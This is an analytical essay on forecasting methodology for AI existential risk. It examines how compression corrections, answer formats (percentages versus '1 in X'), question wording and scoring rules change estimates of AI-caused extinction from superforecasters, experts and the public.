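| Premise | Median, May 2023 | Corrected | Effect on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The systems become possible | 80% | 91% | × 1.14 |
| Strong incentives to build them | 90% | 97% | × 1.08 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 58% | 63% | × 1.09 |
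| Over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 14% | × 0.55 |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 5% | 0.7% | × 0.15 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 34% | × 0.84 |
| Product | 0.21% | 0.02% | × 0.09 |

The correction makes the product about eleven times smaller. Correcting the three likely premises raises it by a third, while correcting the 5% step alone cuts it to about a seventh. Correcting every step except that one would leave the product at 0.13%. With a milder compression factor of 0.8 for all six steps, the product would be 0.09%.

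So if the superforecasters avoided extreme numbers in the way the model assumes, their caution made catastrophe look more likely. Correcting their median overall estimate of 1% also lowers it, to 0.05%. The correction increases the ratio of Carlsmith's product to the superforecasters' from 25 to nearly 300.

There is some reason to correct superforecasters' pooled forecasts. Alur and colleagues found that a similar correction would have improved superforecasters' scores on one set of questions. The original Good Judgment Project also pushed its pooled forecasts toward 0 or 1. But AI Impacts notes that the size of the push depended on how diverse and sophisticated the forecasters were, and that the practice remains controversial. Pushing makes the most sense when forecasters hold different evidence, and these superforecasters had spent months sharing theirs.

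The correction for the 5% step also assumes that doubt pulls answers toward 50%. But forecasters often start from how often similar things have happened, and no technology has ever taken power from all of humanity. Suppose a superforecaster starts at 1% for such an event and then moves only part of the way toward what her reasoning implies. With the same factor of 0.6, an answer of 5% would mean her reasoning implied about 14%. Using 14% for this step and the corrected figures for the other five gives a product of 0.36%, higher than the original 0.21%.

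Updating too little on the earlier premises would also make the 5% too low. If a superforecaster imagines that AI has done a trillion dollars of damage but mostly keeps her current opinion of human competence, she will underestimate the chance of losing control. Raising the 5% to 10% would double the product, and raising it to Carlsmith's 40% would bring the product to 1.7%.

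## Extinction from AI in percentages and in odds

The superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises answered in percentages. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed the public alongside a tournament on threats to humanity, found that asking about a very unlikely event in a different format can change people's answers by a factor of several hundred thousand.

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster gave human extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, and the median expert 6%. For extinction from AI, the medians were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

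The institute put the same questions to 912 college graduates, whose median answers fell between those of the two groups. It then gave the same people a new questionnaire that listed ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "a 1 in X chance".

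| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

People often call "1 in X" answers odds, though strictly they are probabilities. For very rare events, odds and probabilities are almost equal. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270.

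The answers to the two questionnaires are much closer on relative danger. Going by the medians, AI accounts for 40% of the total risk when respondents answer in percentages and half of it when they answer in odds. Respondents may have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but almost no idea what probability to assign to any of them.

Ordinary compression is too weak to produce this gap. Someone who believed the chance was 1 in 30 million, and compressed it toward 50% by a factor of 0.6, would say 0.003%. To say 2%, she would need a factor of about 0.23.

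Small percentages may instead be a way of saying "unlikely". Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave an example in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *#200* (2024). A journalist had asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI will cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist, and put it at about 15%.

### What the two questionnaires cannot separate

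The new questionnaire changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so either change could have lowered the answers. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about which mattered more. One thought the format did, because people see percentages mostly in questions such as who will win an election, where the answer is usually between 5% and 95%, and see odds in lotteries. To this reader, a 0.1% chance of extinction feels low and a 1 in 1,000 chance feels high, although they are the same. Another reader thought a list of very rare events would lower answers more than the format would.

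Karger's team later removed the rarest examples and asked again. Several respondents chose the lowest probability still on the list. Their numbers therefore depended on the examples, although Karger points out that they may only have meant that the risk is very low.

Both explanations are most plausible if respondents had no settled view. Someone who had worked out a 2% chance for herself would write "1 in 50" whatever examples she saw. The order of the questions may also have contributed, because everyone answered in percentages first, and being asked for the same number again can make people think their first answer was wrong.

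An experiment could separate format from examples by giving each of four groups only one version of the question. The institute has filled in two of the four cells:

| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 2% | not tested |
| "1 in X" | not tested | 1 in 30 million |

If the format is responsible, people who answer "1 in X" without examples will also give tiny numbers. If the examples are responsible, tiny percentages will also come from people who see "0.0003%: dying from lightning". One forum reader proposed a similar comparison, which would also show a "1 in X" group a list of common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or a lifetime risk of dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If those examples raised the answers, it would be strong evidence that the list influences people's estimates.

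To test the effect of settled views, the researchers could recruit some people who have already published an estimate and compare how much their answers shift with how much other respondents' answers do. They should also include questions with known answers, such as deaths from bee stings, because otherwise they could learn which version produces lower estimates but not which produces more accurate ones.

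### Would experts shift as much?

A forum reader asked whether the experts' high estimates were also a product of how the question was asked. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee said the effect probably mattered less for the tournament, because most of the experts already had considered views about these risks and superforecasters are more used to converting between percentages and odds.

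The reader accepted this but answered that a shift could be much smaller than the public's six orders of magnitude and still be large. Suppose a new format lowered the superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and the experts' ten thousandfold. The superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000, so the disagreement between the two groups would nearly disappear. By the time of Karger's interview in September 2024, the institute had not tried the second questionnaire on either group.

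The tournament gives some indirect evidence. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion moved neither side much. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the experts' from 6% to 3%. That suggests firm opinions, but people can defend a number for months on one scale without testing it on another. They may also have taken the number from someone else. Karger saw an expert justify a forecast by citing a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster reply that this was only one philosopher's opinion.

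*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys taken before and after a talk at Harvard in which Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Of the 15 respondents with little prior familiarity with the subject, 60% raised their estimates of the risk. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. This fits the employee's expectation, though the sample was tiny and hearing an argument is different from seeing a change of format.

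AI experts haven't necessarily thought carefully about this risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that 63% of 111 AI experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part. The tournament's experts were probably better informed, since they had signed up for months of debate on the subject and 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup.

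### Research on tiny probabilities

Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, lists better ways of asking about tiny probabilities as one of the institute's five research priorities. Morris says that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. Asking may therefore change the judgment. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* reports a similar split, in which people seem oversensitive to rare events when making estimates but give them too little weight in repeated choices. Someone who puts a risk at 2% may therefore still act as if it were zero.

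The institute planned to test whether skilled forecasters can give consistent answers about tiny probabilities, and whether they can give accurate ones in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth. It was also trying comparative questions, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than the risk of being struck by lightning.

In the Rodriguez and Harris interview, Karger demonstrated the comparative method. He asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. The actual figure is about 1 in 50,000. The example of a rare event raised her estimate and made it more accurate, so such examples don't always pull estimates down. But Rodriguez could compare how common allergies and lightning strikes are, and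 no similar comparison is available for extinction from AI.

Karger also described an experiment, led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov, on events whose probabilities researchers can check. A few hundred people had given forecasts by then, and some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not yet know whether the difference would last. The institute does not appear to have published the results.

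In the tournament's short-range questions, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Small percentages can therefore be too low as well as too high, but one surprise is weak evidence about either group's accuracy at 2%, and even weaker evidence about the difference between 2% and 1 in 30 million.

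The public's lower answer is not necessarily the more accurate one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and that a tiny estimate is suspect when the argument is much more likely to be wrong than the event is to happen. Suppose someone has an argument that puts extinction from AI at 1 in 30 million. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of extinction if it is, that possibility alone adds 1 in 100,000. The total is then about 300 times the original figure. Few of the 912 graduates can have had an argument strong enough to support a number that low.

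### Naming loss of control

Wording also affects surveys of AI researchers, though far less. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them, using several versions of a question about extinction. Kestin and Soares report that respondents to one version estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

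Another version of the question included a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". About 660 people answered it, and their answers had a median of 10% and a mean of about 19%. AI Impacts had found the same two medians in 2022, when roughly 150 people answered each question.

If humans go extinct because they cannot control advanced AI, then AI advances have caused human extinction, so the first event cannot be more likely than the second. The medians are therefore in the wrong order. However, different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily gave incoherent answers. The result is incoherent only if both groups would have answered the same question in the same way.

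Chance differences between the groups could explain part of the gap, especially because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. Suppose everyone says either 5% or 10%. The median is 5% if 51% of a group say 5%, but 10% if only 49% do, so a difference of two people in a hundred can double the median. The means in the 2023 survey were much closer together than the medians, which fits this explanation. But chance is a less convincing explanation for a pattern that appeared in both years.

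Naming the cause may have raised the answers, just as mentioning a Soviet invasion of Poland did for the forecasters in Istanbul, who committed the conjunction fallacy. A named cause is also easier to picture. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors took the possibility of a coincidental DNA match more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would match.

The wording also allows a simpler explanation. Respondents may take "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as a given and estimate only whether it will lead to extinction. That estimate is a conditional probability, which can correctly be higher than the probability of extinction from AI in general. If a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that humans lose control and a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment if they do, she should answer 4%, but on this reading she will write 10%.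 Asking people to explain their answers would show how many had misread the question.

The list of possible answers can matter as much as the question. Kestin and Soares adapted the broader question for their audience at Harvard and offered seven ranges as answers. The lowest was "under 5%", which they counted as 2.5% when calculating averages. Someone who believed the chance was 1 in 30 million could not have said so, and their answer would have counted as 2.5%. The median answer before the talk was in the middle range, 40% to 60%. These people had chosen to attend an event about AI and extinction, and they were answering on the assumption that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, so their answers can't be compared directly with the researchers' 5%.

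### Mixed scales in a chain of steps

A stepwise estimate of AI catastrophe usually contains both likely and unlikely steps, and neither percentages nor "1 in X" odds suit both. Percentages are convenient for a step with a probability of 80% but may inflate estimates of one with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If X must be a whole number, respondents using "1 in X" cannot give a probability between 50% and 100%.

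Suppose a judge gives four steps 80% each, which multiply to 41%, and has doubts about a fifth.

- She believes the fifth step has a 1 in 10,000 chance, but on a percentage scale she writes 1%. The product is 0.41% instead of 0.0041%, a hundred times too high.
- She believes the fifth step has a 30% chance, but after reading about lightning and presidents she writes "1 in 1,000". The product is 0.041% instead of 12%, three hundred times too low.

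Compression toward 50% can at most halve the contribution of a likely step, but the effect of showing examples of rare events has no such limit, because they can change the judge's idea of a normal answer. A questionnaire that uses "1 in X" only for the steps its designer considers unlikely would also reveal the designer's opinion.

Stan Pinsent, commenting on Morris's plan, suggested first asking for the order of magnitude (whether X is in the tens, hundreds or thousands) and then narrowing it down. For a likely step, the same method could work for the chance of failure. Every step would then use the same question, with equal room for very low and very high probabilities.

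A judge who never gives a probability below 1% can still arrive at a much smaller chance of extinction by splitting it into steps, since three steps at 1% multiply to 1 in a million. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, expected that splitting the question would lower the estimates considerably. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived, so about 99.99994% of the population would have to die. Grilo suspected that many forecasters were picturing losses of 99% to 99.99% instead.

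The tournament's medians give a rough idea of what such a split would test. Superforecasters gave a 9% chance that some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 1% chance of extinction. Dividing the two implies that about one such catastrophe in nine would go on to kill nearly everyone. The experts' medians, 20% and 6%, imply almost one in three. Dividing medians is as unreliable as multiplying them, but forecasters who saw the resulting conditional probability might want to revise it up or down.

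### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on any of these numbers. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways. Insurers use records of similar past events, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact by combining records of small ones with physics, but there is no comparable theory of how AI will develop. That leaves only the forecaster's personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities for unique events, but they think a government that restricts people's freedom because of such a number owes them an explanation of where it came from.

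A good track record doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary scoring barely notices when someone overestimates rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cautious forecaster differs from the perfect one on only one event in a hundred, and there the difference is tiny. Averaged over all events, the caution adds this much to the Brier score:

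0.01 × (0.01² / 3) ≈ 0.0000003

A difference that small is easily hidden by luck in which events happen. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the perfect forecaster would need around a trillion forecasts for a 95% chance of scoring better. Under logarithmic scoring, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the number is around a hundred million.

Those figures assume that the two people forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, luck affects both scores almost equally, and by a rough calculation the number of questions needed falls to about 100,000 under either rule. If every question has a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough, though that is still a lot of rare events for one person to forecast. Karger's questions about lightning and bee stings avoid this problem because researchers can compare the answers with known frequencies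 instead of waiting for outcomes. The answers could show that a forecaster never goes below 1%, but not what probability she should give for extinction from AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect overestimates. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring adds an incentive to avoid very low estimates, because the penalty is infinite if a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens. They deliberately leave out reasons to expect underestimates, because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict AI development.

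Freitas Groff (2023), *AI Reference Classes*, partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that no past events are similar enough. It collects comparisons for the risk from AI that exceeds human abilities. These give a chance of human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines them. A range that wide supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about unreliability. But even its lowest figure is 3,000 times the public's 1 in 30 million, and it is for an earlier deadline.

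Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they think that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their essay, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase it, and that governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk is high. This seems right, since the argument about scoring shows that a forecaster's 1% could really be 1 in a million but gives no reason to act as if it were.

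Karger advises testing whether a decision changes when one replaces the superforecasters' estimate (roughly 0.3%) with the experts' (roughly 3%). Suppose a safety programme would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth, and costs as much as a government would normally spend to save 1,000 lives. Counting only people alive today, the programme is worth the money if the risk is above 1 in 800,000. Both 0.3% and 3% are far above that, so the government doesn't need to decide which group to believe. At 1 in 30 million, the programme would save only about 27 lives in expectation and would not be worth the money.
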